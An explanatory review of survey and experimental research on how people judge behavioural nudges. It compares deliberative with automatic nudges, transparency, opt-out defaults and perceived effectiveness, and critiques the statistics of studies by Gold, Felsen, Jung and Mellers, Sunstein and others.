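Most surveys don't make clear whose behaviour the respondent is thinking about. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 872 Americans and 843 Britons whether it would be acceptable to use certain methods on them personally. The researchers recruited people with university email addresses through an online platform, so the sample does not represent either country.

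Each respondent read about five methods, one each for exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and personal finance. Policy-makers had used all of them in practice. The instructions said that the methods were designed to help people make the best decisions for their own health and wellbeing. The researchers varied three other things between respondents:

- **Transparency.** A respondent saw either five transparent methods, such as graphic warnings on cigarette packets, or five opaque ones, whose way of working is harder to identify.
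- **Designer.** The methods came from top researchers, the government or a top advertising company.
- **Argument.** Respondents read an argument that the method would work, an argument that it would backfire, or both. For the cigarette warnings, the negative argument was that smokers would become defensive and smoke more.

Respondents then rated each method in four ways. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how easily they could identify the way it would change their behaviour. On scales from 1 to 9, they rated how much they wanted to change their behaviour through it, how likely it was to change their behaviour for the better, and how acceptable it was to use the method on them.

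Mean acceptability was 7.3 for exercise, 7.0 for diet, 6.6 for smoking and 6.5 for alcohol, all well above the scale's midpoint of 5. Finance was the exception at 4.7. Transparent methods averaged 7.0 for acceptability and opaque ones 5.9. However, respondents rated the transparent methods only modestly easier to identify, at 69 out of 100 compared with 59, and for diet these ratings did not differ reliably.

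The other two variations had little effect. Acceptability averaged 6.5 for researchers, 6.4 for advertisers and 6.3 for the government. It was 6.6 with only the positive argument, 6.3 with both arguments and 6.3 with only the negative one.

Gold and colleagues also examined which ratings predicted acceptability. Perceived effectiveness was a stronger predictor than ease of identification in every area except exercise, where the two were about equal. Among smokers rating the smoking methods, the coefficient was 0.46 for effectiveness and almost zero for ease of identification. So the smokers, whom these methods were meant to help, cared whether the methods would work, but their ratings didn't show that they cared about being able to see how.

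The researchers suspected that effectiveness matters because people want to change. Someone who thinks a method will help her exercise more would want to use it, and would therefore find it acceptable. To test this, they added desire to change to the statistical model. If effectiveness works through desire, its coefficient should then shrink. For exercise, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero (full mediation). In the other four areas, it fell but did not disappear (partial mediation).

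Gold and colleagues take this as evidence that people accept nudges partly because the nudges would make them better off by their own judgment. It is the most direct evidence on Clara's reason for approving, but it has two weaknesses. The question about desire asked how much respondents wanted to change "through the psychological method", so a low score could come from someone who doesn't want to change or from someone who does but dislikes the method. It is also unclear which attitude influences the other. A person may say she does not want to use a method because she finds it unacceptable, and this could shrink the coefficients in the same way. The arguments for and against each method might have settled this if they had changed how effective people thought the method was, but they barely changed those opinions.

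The low score for finance is also relevant to personal goals. At the end of the survey, 63 percent said that psychological methods should not be used for investment decisions, and 53 percent said the same about savings. Fewer than 10 percent objected to their use in any other area. Gold and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone agrees on what is healthy, but the best financial product depends on a person's attitude to risk. A traffic-light label that marks risky investments in red could steer some people away from investments that suit them. Respondents may also have suspected that a bank would choose a default that was profitable for the bank. However, the finance result is based on only two methods, and the opaque one was the only default in the study.

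### Wanting nudges for other people

People may approve of nudges in general partly because they want to change how other people behave. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In most of the studies that looked at respondents' own habits, smokers supported tobacco control less than non-smokers did, and regular drinkers supported intrusive alcohol policies less than other people did. Smokers' lower approval of subliminal advertising fits this pattern.

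Self-interest is one explanation. Non-smokers get cleaner air from a smoking ban and give up nothing. Diepeveen and colleagues think self-interest may also help explain why women tend to support restrictions more than men do, since women in richer countries smoke and drink less.

The pattern is much less clear for food and exercise. Only six studies in the review compared people's views with their own diet or physical activity, and four found no significant link. The review also contains little about nudges. Of the 288 types of intervention in the review, 64 percent restricted or removed choices, 26 percent used incentives or penalties, and 10 percent provided information. The findings may not apply to nudges, because a smoker who opposes a ban might welcome a nudge that helps her quit.

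An American experiment shows that a single word can affect whom respondents have in mind. The 85 participants rated their support for four policies: a fuel tax, harsher penalties for petty crime, tax incentives for community service and tax credits for saving. One group read explanations addressed to "you", for example that you will drive less when you need to pay more for gasoline, while the other read the same explanations about "people".

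The group that read "you" supported the policies less, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. That group also thought the policies less likely to achieve their goals, but no more likely to have unintended consequences. When the researchers controlled for the belief about success, the wording no longer significantly affected support. Respondents apparently found it easier to believe that incentives would change other people than that incentives would change them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Among those who read "you", people who felt more in control of their own actions were less supportive.

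None of these four policies was a nudge, so the researchers included nudges such as an organ donation default in a follow-up with 296 people. They also added versions that explained the policy without mentioning "you" or "people", and versions that gave no explanation. Respondents who read these versions reported thinking about people in general significantly more than those who read "you" did. The large international surveys describe policies in similarly impersonal terms, so many of the people who approved of sweet-free checkouts may have been thinking of other shoppers rather than themselves.

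Gold and colleagues found a weaker form of the same tendency. Their respondents thought the methods for diet, smoking, alcohol and finance would work slightly better on the population than on themselves, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the nine-point scale. They thought the exercise methods would work better on themselves. The same people found the health methods acceptable for their own use, so a wish to change others cannot fully explain approval.

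People can have that wish for different reasons. Someone who pays for other people's illnesses through taxes or insurance has a stake in their diets. Others may want people to live differently, even in matters that people should be free to decide for themselves. Economists call this second kind of wish a meddlesome preference. A yes-or-no question about a policy doesn't distinguish either kind of supporter from people like Clara, who want the nudge for themselves.

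### Why people reject opt-out charges

The opt-out carbon charge and the opt-out donation did not get majority support in Europe or the United States. People might reject them because they do not share the aim, because they dislike losing money, or because nobody asked for their consent.

Disagreement with the aim explains only part of the result. The carbon charge and the green energy default both serve the climate, yet most Europeans approved only of the default. The aims are not equally popular, though. In the Swedish survey, respondents rated green electricity 5.7 out of 7 as a goal and less flying 4.8, the lowest of the five goals.

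The dislike of losing money explains this contrast better, since the carbon charge came with a price and the green energy default did not. But people do not object to every policy that uses money. *Factors affecting public acceptance of healthy lifestyle nudges* reports an experiment in which 318 people each evaluated one of eight ways to encourage healthier choices in a supermarket. The two that used small financial incentives were no less acceptable than the six nudges. This is only indirect evidence, because a shopper offered a small incentive still decides what to buy, while an opt-out charge takes money from anyone who does nothing.

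The Swedish survey offers a closer comparison. Its nudge against flying came from Reisch and Sunstein's questionnaire, where the only policy on flying is the opt-out carbon charge. Swedes rated this nudge at 3.8 out of 7 and a tax at 4.1, a difference too small to be reliable. If losing money were the main objection, the tax should have scored lower, because nobody can opt out of it. The 360 respondents who wanted less flying preferred the tax, while the 119 who didn't want less flying preferred the nudge. Perhaps those who shared the aim thought everyone should pay, and saw the opt-out as a loophole for travellers who notice it.

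Lack of consent cannot be a sufficient explanation either, because most people approve of the green energy default, which also enrols people without asking them. A tax does not require each taxpayer's consent, though an elected parliament normally has to pass it.

The evidence best fits Reisch and Sunstein's own explanation, that people object to losing money without their consent. The cause must matter too, because Italians and Hungarians preferred the 50-euro donation to the 10-euro carbon charge.

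Researchers could separate the explanations by asking one group whether they want to donate 50 euros, enrolling a second group with a right to opt out, and proposing a compulsory 50-euro levy to a third. If people mainly object to not being asked, the question should be much more popular than the opt-out. If they mainly dislike losing money, the levy should be the least popular. If they do not care about the cause, all three should be unpopular.

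### Sharing a goal without wanting to be steered towards it

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, challenges the inference that people who have a goal want to be nudged towards it. Behavioural economists often conclude that people who know the standard health advice but don't follow it are failing to do what they want and would welcome a nudge. But a person who knows that she should eat more vegetables and orders chips may not be making a mistake, because she may value both her health and chips and have decided in favour of chips that day.

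Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "better off, as judged by themselves". One refers to the judgment people would make if they were free of errors such as inattention and weak self-control. This meaning covers many nudges, but somebody has to work out what the corrected judgment would be. There is no independent way to check the answer, so the nudge's designer could substitute her own view of a good diet for the customer's. On this reading, Sugden says, the phrase no longer works as a rejection of paternalism.

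The other meaning refers to people who themselves recognise that they have a self-control problem, like Clara with her afternoon chocolate. It makes sense to say that Clara wants the nudge, but Sugden thinks there are far fewer such cases than Thaler and Sunstein suppose.

Sunstein replies that the question in Sugden's title is empirical and that the answer is yes, at least in the sense that strong majorities in many countries endorse nudges towards healthy lifestyles. He recognises the objection that general attitudes do not answer this specific question. Sugden defends his original claim in a rejoinder. The claim is about an argument in *Nudge*, and majority support in a survey cannot show that a phrase has only one meaning.

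Gold and colleagues provide better evidence than the surveys Sunstein cites, because they asked respondents about their own behaviour. Their results support Sunstein on health, where people found the methods acceptable for themselves, but not on finance. Even then, people can accept a method without wanting it. The findings of van Gestel and colleagues support Sugden on another point. If approval came mainly from people who wanted help with self-control, those who found healthy eating difficult should have been more accepting of the nudges, but they were not. Many people probably approve of health nudges because they like the goal, which doesn't mean they are asking for help to reach it.

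Sunstein accepts that his test has trouble with cases like that of Gretchen, who would be happy with her lunches whether or not she was nudged. For such cases he suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people typically select when they have to make an active choice. In the cafeteria, the manager could tell customers what is in each dish, ask them to order without any option placed first, and see how many choose the salad.

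## Deliberative nudges compared with automatic ones

A customer who wants to eat less sugar might welcome a label on the muffins, which is a deliberative nudge, but resent the manager for moving them round the corner, which is an automatic one. When researchers compare the two kinds, people usually prefer the deliberative nudge. The preference ranges from very large to barely noticeable, and its size seems to depend largely on which nudges the researchers chose to compare.

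### Programmes that work consciously or subconsciously

Felsen and colleagues made this comparison in the cafeteria and four other settings: online shopping, exercise at work, saving for retirement and productivity. They told each of the American and Canadian respondents outright whether the company's programme worked subconsciously or through conscious deliberation. They also told everyone that studies had shown the programme to work.

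Many respondents disagreed with the description they had read. Half of those told that a programme worked subconsciously rated its influence as more conscious than subconscious, and 17 percent of those told that it worked consciously rated its influence as more subconscious. Felsen and colleagues therefore first analysed only the respondents who agreed with the description they had read. These respondents preferred the deliberative version in every setting except productivity. When the analysis included everyone, the preference also disappeared in the eating setting.

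| Setting | p-value, matching respondents | p-value, everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| Online shopping | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Exercise | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Retirement saving | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Productivity | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the predicted direction, if people had no real preference. Counting gaps in both directions would be more cautious and would double these values, putting exercise at 0.05, the conventional cutoff for significance.

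The two sets of results differ for eating, although Felsen and colleagues describe them as similar. The results for everyone are more trustworthy, because dropping respondents undoes the random assignment. Among people who read about the moved sweets, those who saw the influence as more conscious liked the programme more (a correlation of 0.21), so dropping them lowers that group's average. Among people who read about the labels, those who saw the influence as subconscious liked the programme less, so dropping them raises the average. The exclusions would therefore produce a gap even if the two versions were equally popular.

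The 0.48-point gap between labels and moved sweets almost certainly comes from the restricted sample. About 550 people read one version of the eating vignette, and a gap that large among all of them would have given a p-value far below 0.38. The 155 people who compared the two cafeterias side by side did favour the labels, which is some evidence of a preference. Moving the sweets still made the job more attractive on average, scoring 6.33 on a scale where 5 is neutral.

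The productivity result puzzled the researchers. They suspected that respondents expected the company to benefit, so they rewrote the vignettes to make clear that the worker would. People still showed no preference.

### Authenticity and wanting help

Felsen and colleagues also asked how far people's decisions under the programme would reflect their "authentic preferences". In all five settings, respondents who saw the influence as more conscious expected their decisions to be more authentic, but the correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.25. Expected authenticity correlated more strongly with favouring the programme, from 0.32 for productivity to 0.57 for exercise. Many people evidently thought they could make authentic choices under a programme that influenced them subconsciously.

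Before reading the vignette, respondents rated how much they could use help with decisions of that kind. Those who wanted more help were more favourable to both kinds of programme, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.36. Van Gestel and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who had trouble eating well were no more likely to accept nudges. Both findings can be true, because someone can struggle with her diet without wanting her employer's help.

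Wanting help did little to change which version people preferred, except in eating, where people who wanted less help had a stronger preference for labels (p = 0.039). The eating result is weak evidence because the researchers ran this test in all five settings. If there were no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Information or a default for the same goal

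Jung and Mellers found a much larger preference for deliberative nudges. In their first study, 250 Americans judged 13 policies. Support was lowest, at 20 percent, for road markings that make drivers feel they are speeding up, and highest, at 83 percent, for information about retirement income. The deliberative policies mostly got more support, but only 26 percent supported one of them, a government website where people could track their spending, energy use and phone bills. Respondents worried about their privacy and did not trust the government with the information.

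For a closer comparison, Jung and Mellers wrote two policies for each of five goals, one that provided information and one that set a default, and asked 800 other Americans to judge all ten.

| Goal | Support for information (%) | Support for default (%) | Gap in points | Opposition to default (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance | 88 | 57 | 31 | 33 |
| Retirement saving | 88 | 57 | 31 | 33 |
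| Paying off credit cards | 82 | 41 | 41 | 47 |
| Organ donation | 82 | 39 | 43 | 51 |
| Saving water in hotels | 82 | 61 | 21 | 28 |

Average support was 84 percent for information and 51 percent for defaults. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings were about 1.7 and 0.2, a gap of 1.5 points. Describing the effects on "you" rather than on society, or mentioning costs rather than benefits, moved the averages by less than 0.2 points.

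Respondents also saw the defaults as a greater threat to autonomy, rating them 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.94 for information. Jung and Mellers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in support this could explain. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

1. Perceived threat was 1.40 points lower for information than for defaults.
2. Among nudges of the same kind, each extra point of perceived threat went with 0.26 points less support.

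Multiplying 1.40 by 0.26 gives 0.36 points, about a quarter of the gap. In a separate calculation, the belief that information was more necessary for changing behaviour accounts for 0.67 points, nearly half the gap. The two amounts cannot simply be added, because someone who thinks a nudge is unnecessary may also find it more threatening.

Concern for autonomy may explain even less than a quarter of the preference for deliberative nudges. Respondents said whether they supported each policy before rating its threat to autonomy, and a person who has just opposed a policy may call it threatening to justify her answer. In the first study, the two kinds of nudge had nearly the same threat ratings, 3.40 for automatic and 3.28 for deliberative, yet respondents supported the deliberative ones more. Concern for autonomy therefore does not explain the preference in general.

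### Who objects most

In Jung and Mellers' two studies, individualists, who believe that government interferes too much in people's lives, opposed nudges most strongly. In the first study, individualism correlated with support at −0.38 for automatic nudges and −0.35 for deliberative ones. In the second, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.14. Individualists tended to think nudges were unnecessary and sent people the wrong message about their ability to decide for themselves. Adding information would not remove these objections, because they concern the government's role as well as its methods.

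People with a stronger desire for control tended to be less supportive of nudges, mainly automatic ones. Desire for control correlated with support at −0.20 and −0.11 for automatic nudges in the two studies, but only −0.07 and −0.02 for deliberative ones.

Jung and Mellers draw the same conclusion about reactant people, who tend to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, but the evidence for it is weak. In the second study, reactance correlated almost equally with support for both kinds of nudge, at −0.18 and −0.15, and in the first study it barely correlated with support for either. Conservatives supported both somewhat less, and if anything they objected more to the deliberative nudges.

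### Financial nudges in Australia

Van den Akker and Sunstein (2025), in *Do people like financial nudges?*, found a far smaller preference. They worked with a large Australian financial institution and analysed answers from 1,891 people in a sample representative of Australia. They described 18 interventions and classed 12 as automatic and six as deliberative. The automatic ones included a pre-selected option for repaying a credit card, and the deliberative ones included feedback on progress towards a savings goal.

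Each description came in two versions, one of which also explained how the intervention worked. This made 36 scenarios, and each respondent rated eight of them. For each scenario, respondents scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements, such as "I approve of this intervention" and "I find this intervention manipulative".

Approval averaged 3.5. It was 0.15 points higher for deliberative nudges than for automatic ones, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, gender and income. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.13, so the gap was about 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a deliberative nudge would be higher than one of an automatic nudge only about 54 percent of the time. The difference between women and men was almost as large, at 0.13 points, and approval was 0.18 points higher for nudges about saving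 than for nudges about spending.

Respondents also rated deliberative nudges 0.16 points higher on ethics and 0.13 points lower on manipulation than automatic ones. These differences are statistically significant, but the type of nudge alone predicts little about a person's opinion of it.

The result depends partly on how the researchers sorted the nudges. They classed three types as automatic that fit the deliberative category at least as well:

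- telling people what most Australians spend or save
- giving personal feedback, such as how much someone spends on takeaway coffee
- asking people in advance how much of a tax refund they want to save

Moving all three to the deliberative side increases the gap between the simple averages from 0.14 to 0.20 points, which is still a small preference.

Explaining more fully how a nudge works made no difference to approval. The estimated effect was −0.005 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11 points either way, which rules out a large effect. However, even the versions without the extra explanation were fairly open. For example, everyone who read about the credit card default learned that people are more likely to choose a pre-selected option. People may still object to an undisclosed nudge.

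### Separating deliberation from transparency

Labels are usually easier to recognise than smaller plates, so people who prefer labels may value their transparency rather than the deliberation they prompt. Hansen and Jespersen separate deliberation from transparency in a two-by-two grid.

The first dimension is whether a nudge is deliberative (their type 2) or automatic (their type 1). In their account, even type 2 nudges affect automatic thinking, but only to direct a person's attention or shape the premises of a conscious choice.

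The second dimension is transparency. Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge transparent if the person encountering it could reasonably be expected to work out both its purpose and its method. The examples below are theirs.

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberative (type 2)** | A picture of a fly in a urinal, which makes users pay attention to their aim | Wording the risks of medical treatments to favour one of them |
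| **Automatic (type 1)** | Road markings that create an illusion drivers soon notice | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |

The medical example shows that a nudge can engage deliberation and still be hidden. A patient may think hard about a treatment without realising that the doctor chose the wording to make it attractive. The road markings work automatically, but drivers can notice the influence afterwards. A driver brakes before she has had time to think, then realises that the lines created an illusion.

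In *Which nudges get support?*, Wissmann and Suessmair (2025) surveyed 135 people online about nudges for health and sustainability. They predicted that support would be highest for transparent deliberative nudges, followed by transparent automatic, hidden automatic and finally hidden deliberative ones. This order held for sustainability and for the two topics combined, but apparently not for health alone.

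The order matters because deliberation raises support among transparent nudges and lowers it among hidden ones. Suppose, for illustration, that average support was 4 for transparent deliberative nudges, 3 for transparent automatic ones, 2 for hidden automatic ones and 1 for hidden deliberative ones. Deliberative and automatic nudges would then both average 2.5, while transparent nudges would average 3.5 and hidden ones 1.5. Researchers who compared only labels (4) with smaller plates (2) might attribute the gap to deliberation, even though people had no overall preference for deliberative nudges.

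The study had 135 respondents and used different nudges in each cell, so it cannot establish how large these effects are. But it gives a reason to doubt that people value conscious thought for its own sake. They may dislike someone secretly shaping their reasons even more than someone secretly shaping their habits.

Other evidence on transparency is mixed. Gold and colleagues found that people considered transparent methods more acceptable, but their transparent and opaque methods were also different interventions. Van den Akker and Sunstein described the same intervention with and without an explanation and found no effect.

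A food survey by Dominic Lemken and colleagues at the University of Göttingen suggests the opposite. One default in the survey was a pre-filled shopping basket. According to FoodNavigator's *Big Brother is nudging you* (2024), respondents supported the basket more when it carried a "climate-friendly" label.

Shoppers would see that label while choosing, whereas the Australian explanations only told survey respondents more about the mechanism. People might care only about the first kind of openness. But the label also gives people a reason to like the basket, so its effect may have little to do with transparency.

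### When the two versions have different consequences

Even if a label and a default were equally transparent, a harder problem would remain, because a default determines what a customer gets even if she ignores it, while a label she ignores has no effect. People may therefore prefer the label because they dislike what the default does, without objecting to automatic influence as such.

All five automatic nudges in Jung and Mellers' second study were defaults, so this problem affects the whole comparison. The credit card policy, for example, would make full repayment the default. Someone who overlooked this could accidentally empty her bank account, a risk that information about the benefits of full repayment does not create.

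Felsen and colleagues avoided defaults in the vignettes about eating, shopping, exercise and retirement, but the paired programmes still differed in content. To encourage exercise, one company slowed its lift, while the other displayed the health benefits of taking the stairs. The slower lift takes up more time every day, so it might not count as a nudge under Hausman and Welch's stricter definition. In the shopping pair, the automatic programme moved less necessary items to the bottom of the page, while the deliberative one displayed the shopper's card balance and budget. A respondent could reject the automatic programme because she does not want a company deciding what she needs.

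Two pairs come closer to a fair test. In the retirement vignettes, both companies told employees at every pay rise what they would gain by saving more of it. One showed the extra leisure as icons of tropical beaches, and the other showed the money in a detailed table. People clearly preferred the table, even with all respondents included. This is good evidence of a preference that does not depend on defaults or extra costs, although the table also gave more exact information than the icons.

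The other close pair is Jung and Mellers' hotel policy. In both versions, the hotel washes towels only if guests put them on the floor, but the deliberative version also informs guests of this default. Support was 21 points higher for the deliberative version. The default's consequences cannot explain the gap, since the default is the same in both. Part of the gap may instead reflect what the government requires of the hotel, which is to adopt the default in the automatic version but only to inform guests in the deliberative one.

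This was also the smallest of the five gaps. In the other four pairs, only one version had a default, and the gaps were 31 to 43 points. The extra 10 to 22 points may measure how much people dislike the consequences of those defaults, though the policies also differ in subject.

Lemken and colleagues compared two ways of getting shoppers to donate when they bought regional milk products. One made the donation automatic unless shoppers objected, and the other asked whether they wanted to donate. FoodNavigator reports that acceptance was no higher when shoppers were asked. If people mainly disliked automatic influence, they should have preferred the question. Perhaps respondents did not want to be approached for a donation in either way. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people reject opt-out donations mainly because nobody asks them first, although a small donation on milk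 may bother them less than 50 euros on a tax return.

The Australian ratings provide another check, because van den Akker and Sunstein applied each mechanism to both spending and saving. These are the mean approval ratings, out of 5, for the versions without the added explanation:

| Mechanism | Spending | Saving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Pre-selected credit card repayment: 3.26 | Savings account opened with a new bank account: 3.69 | 0.43 |
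| Automatic payment | Bills: 3.17 | Part of each pay into savings: 3.75 | 0.58 |
| Hidden balance | Money available to spend: 2.90 | Savings: 3.21 | 0.31 |
| Feedback on a goal (deliberative) | Monthly budget: 3.66 | Savings target: 3.75 | 0.09 |

The gap in approval between automatic bill payment and automatic saving is nearly four times the gap between deliberative and automatic nudges in general. The bill payment and the transfer to savings both use a direct debit that runs without further thought, but the bill payment would go through whatever the amount, while the transfer leaves the money with its owner. With the added explanation, the automatic transfer to savings was the best liked of all 36 scenarios, with a rating of 3.78.

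A few unpopular items also account for much of the overall difference. Leaving out the interventions that hide people's balances reduces the gap between the simple averages from 0.14 to 0.08 points, and leaving out automatic bill payment as well reduces it to 0.04. Removing unpopular items from one side will always raise that side's average, so this does not prove the preference is an illusion. But hiding a balance takes away information that people use, and they could object to that without objecting to automatic nudges in general.

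### How the subject changes the result

If consequences matter, the same kind of nudge should be more acceptable for some subjects than for others. Turetski, Rondina and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical*, tested this by combining three features in every possible way:

- **Subject.** Organ donation, retirement saving, flu vaccination, flood insurance or electric vehicles.
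- **Type of intervention.** A default, an incentive, a reminder, making information more noticeable, or telling people what others do.
- **Rationale.** One of five closing sentences, such as a reminder that people could resist the intervention.

This produced 125 scenarios. Each participant read five, plus one extreme case shown to everyone, and rated each on seven-point scales. Every type of intervention appeared with every topic, so a default could not score badly merely because the researchers had used it only for organ donation.

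A nudge's type and subject both affected its acceptability, but type mattered far more. The chi-square statistic, which measures how strongly the ratings varied with a feature, was 283 for type and 26 for subject. Participants found defaults less acceptable on average than every other type, and more threatening to autonomy. The rationale had no overall effect.

The differences in acceptability between types of intervention also varied by subject (p = 0.006). For organ donation, for instance, telling people what others do seemed less acceptable than a reminder. Turetski and colleagues treat such details as leads for later research, since they examined many combinations and some differences would appear by chance. Defaults, however, were among the least acceptable options for almost every subject. There was no evidence that the subject changed how threatening to autonomy people found one type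 compared with another.

The sample limits how far these results apply. The researchers recruited 1,245 people from the United States and Canada through an online marketplace and kept 483, mainly because many failed the attention checks. They also forgot to include the questions about age, sex and country of residence, so nobody can tell how closely the participants resembled the public.

Testing both types of nudge on the same subjects makes them only partly comparable. A default and a reminder about flu vaccination share a purpose, but only the default changes what happens to someone who does nothing. People may therefore rate defaults low either because of that consequence or because the influence is automatic. These ratings are also weak evidence of how people view automatic nudges that are not defaults, such as changing where sweets are placed.

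People do approve of some defaults. Most Europeans approve of green energy defaults, and Australians rated the default savings account slightly above the average deliberative nudge. A customer who never notices that account loses nothing, since it stays empty until she puts money in it.

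## How beliefs about effectiveness change approval

People who prefer a label to a default may be assuming that the label works about as well. Most surveys don't tell respondents how effective each nudge is, so a preference for deliberative nudges could rest partly on optimism about how well information works. *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* (Sunstein, 2016) examined whether the preference holds when people can no longer assume that the two kinds of nudge are about equally effective.

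### Choosing between two nudges

Sunstein asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between deliberative nudges, such as statistical information and factual disclosures, and automatic ones, such as defaults and graphic warnings. In important contexts, most people preferred the deliberative nudge. But when he asked them to assume that the automatic nudge was significantly more effective, many chose it instead. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded in surprisingly similar ways.

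The assumption about effectiveness matters because it determines how much benefit people give up when they choose the option that encourages deliberation. Suppose a customer has to choose between nutrition labels and moving the sweets. If she expects either to cut sales of sweets by 10 percent, she can choose the labels without losing any benefit. If she has to assume that the labels would cut sales by only 2 percent and the move by 10 percent, choosing the labels means losing most of it. Customers who then switch to moving the sweets have only a limited preference for deliberation, while those who stay with the labels either care a lot about deliberation or don't care much about sugar.

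Asking people to choose between two nudges doesn't measure whether they approve of either. Someone who picks the labels may also be happy for the manager to move the sweets, and someone who switches to the more effective nudge may still dislike it.

### Judging one policy at a time

Seeing two policies together can change what people think of them. Davidai and Shafir (2018), in *Are ‘nudges’ getting a fair shot?*, compared joint evaluation, in which people judge policies side by side, with separate evaluation, in which they judge a policy on its own. In joint evaluation, people strongly preferred traditional policies, such as educational campaigns, to automatic policies, which work without deliberation. This preference was significantly weaker in separate evaluation, where people were more likely to endorse the automatic policies and found them less paternalistic.

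A likely reason is that knowing about an alternative gives people grounds to object. A customer who hears only that the manager has moved the sweets will probably think about sugar and the walk round the corner. If she also hears that the manager could have put up labels, the move may seem unnecessarily intrusive. Learning that the move works better than labels would give her a reason to accept it again. When Davidai and Shafir told people the policies' relative effectiveness, people were willing to endorse the automatic ones even in joint evaluation.

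This finding suggests that some of the reported gaps between deliberative and automatic nudges may be too large. Jung and Mellers had the same people judge both kinds of policy, so the contrast may have inflated the 33-point gap they found. Felsen and colleagues' cafeteria results fit the same pattern, because a preference for labels among all respondents appeared only in the side-by-side comparison.

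Which survey format is better depends on whose reaction is being predicted. A minister deciding between a label and a default compares the two, so a survey that presents both (joint evaluation) will help her predict the public debate. A canteen customer normally sees only the arrangement the manager chose, so a survey that presents one option alone (separate evaluation) is a better guide to her reaction.

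Reynolds, Archer and colleagues (2019), in *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, ruled out comparisons altogether by showing each respondent a single policy. They surveyed 7,058 people from an online panel representative of England and assigned each one at random to one of 12 policies. Some respondents also read evidence that the policy would work. These are the results for those who did not:

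| Percent supporting the policy | Alcohol | Tobacco | High-calorie snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic warning labels | 76 | 89 | 71 |
| Smaller servings or packs | 52 | 68 | 57 |
| Higher prices | 48 | 74 | 50 |
| No sales in corner shops | 44 | 62 | 33 |

The graphic warning labels and the smaller sizes are nudges, while the price rise and the sales ban are not. Average support was 78 percent for the labels and 59 percent for smaller sizes, so people can have strong preferences between policies without seeing them side by side. But Sunstein classifies graphic warnings as automatic nudges, so the labels' lead is not evidence that people prefer nudges that encourage deliberation.

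### Effective nudges that people reject

Cadario and Chandon (2019), in *Effectiveness or Consumer Acceptance?*, reviewed healthy-eating nudges ranging from nutrition labels to smaller portions and found that acceptance fell as effectiveness rose, the opposite of what we would expect if people cared about effectiveness. Overall, 64 percent of women and 52 percent of men approved of the nudges, but only 43 percent of respondents approved of the most effective kind, reductions in portion and package size.

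The two researchers also measured effectiveness in a meta-analysis, which combined 299 results from 96 field experiments. They used field experiments because what people say they eat differs from what they actually eat, as Chandon explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Which healthy eating nudges work best*. The nudges fell into three broad groups: cognitive nudges, which inform people; affective ones, which appeal to feelings; and behavioural ones, which act on behaviour more directly. A typical nudge study changed eating by 0.12 standard deviations, according to *Which Healthy Eating Nudges Work Best?*, but the expected change under the best conditions was 0.74. Half of that improvement came from switching from cognitive to behavioural nudges.

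Yet approval rose with perceived effectiveness. Both findings can be true because respondents don't know the results of field experiments, and their guesses about what works can be wrong. Suppose that 80 percent of people who think a nudge works approve of it, and 50 percent of people who doubt that it works approve of it. If 70 percent think labels work, approval of labels is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 percent. If only 20 percent think smaller portions work, approval of smaller portions is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 percent. Smaller portions then get less approval than labels, regardless of how well they actually work.

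The English survey suggests that people do make this mistake. Respondents rated how effective they believed the snack policies to be on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings can be compared with estimates, cited by Reynolds and colleagues, of what similar measures achieve.

| Policy on snacks | Estimated effect of a similar measure | Perceived effectiveness | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic warning labels | Calorie labels on menus: 7.8% less energy bought per meal | 3.77 | 71 |
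| Higher prices | Tax on sugary drinks: 9.6% lower sales | 3.26 | 50 |
| Smaller packets | Smaller portions and packages: 8.5–13.5% less energy eaten per day | 3.06 | 57 |
| No sales in corner shops | Fewer foods of one kind on offer: 17% less of it eaten | 3.04 | 33 |

The measures in the second column differ from the policies in the survey, and their outcomes differ too, so the order is only approximate. Still, respondents had the most confidence in the labels, which probably have the smallest effect.

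Cadario and Chandon conclude that governments and companies should correct people's misconceptions about which nudges work. They also recommend stressing that a nudge can benefit both health and business, since approval was higher among people who believed this, especially conservatives.

Correcting misconceptions about effectiveness would probably not be enough. English respondents considered smaller packets and the corner-shop ban equally ineffective, yet 57 percent supported the packets and 33 percent the ban. People evidently dislike some policies for reasons other than effectiveness, and those reasons may be connected to what makes the policies work. For example, a smaller packet is effective because it affects everyone who buys one, including people who would have ignored a label, but some customers resent it for the same reason.

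### The link with perceived effectiveness

Petrescu, Hollands and colleagues (2016), in *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, asked 1,093 people in England and 1,082 in the United States about five ways to reduce sugary drink consumption. Three were nudges (smaller portions, differently shaped containers and a different place on the shelf), and the other two were a tax and education. In both countries, education was the most acceptable and the tax the least, and a majority supported moving the drinks.

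The researchers told one group that people would be conscious of how the interventions affected them, told another that people would not be aware of it, and told a third nothing about awareness. These descriptions did not significantly change how acceptable people found any intervention in either country. This is a cleaner test than Felsen and colleagues' because the intervention stayed the same and only the account of how it worked changed. Felsen and colleagues had also referred to a "subconsciously driven bias", and Petrescu and colleagues suspect that those words put people off.

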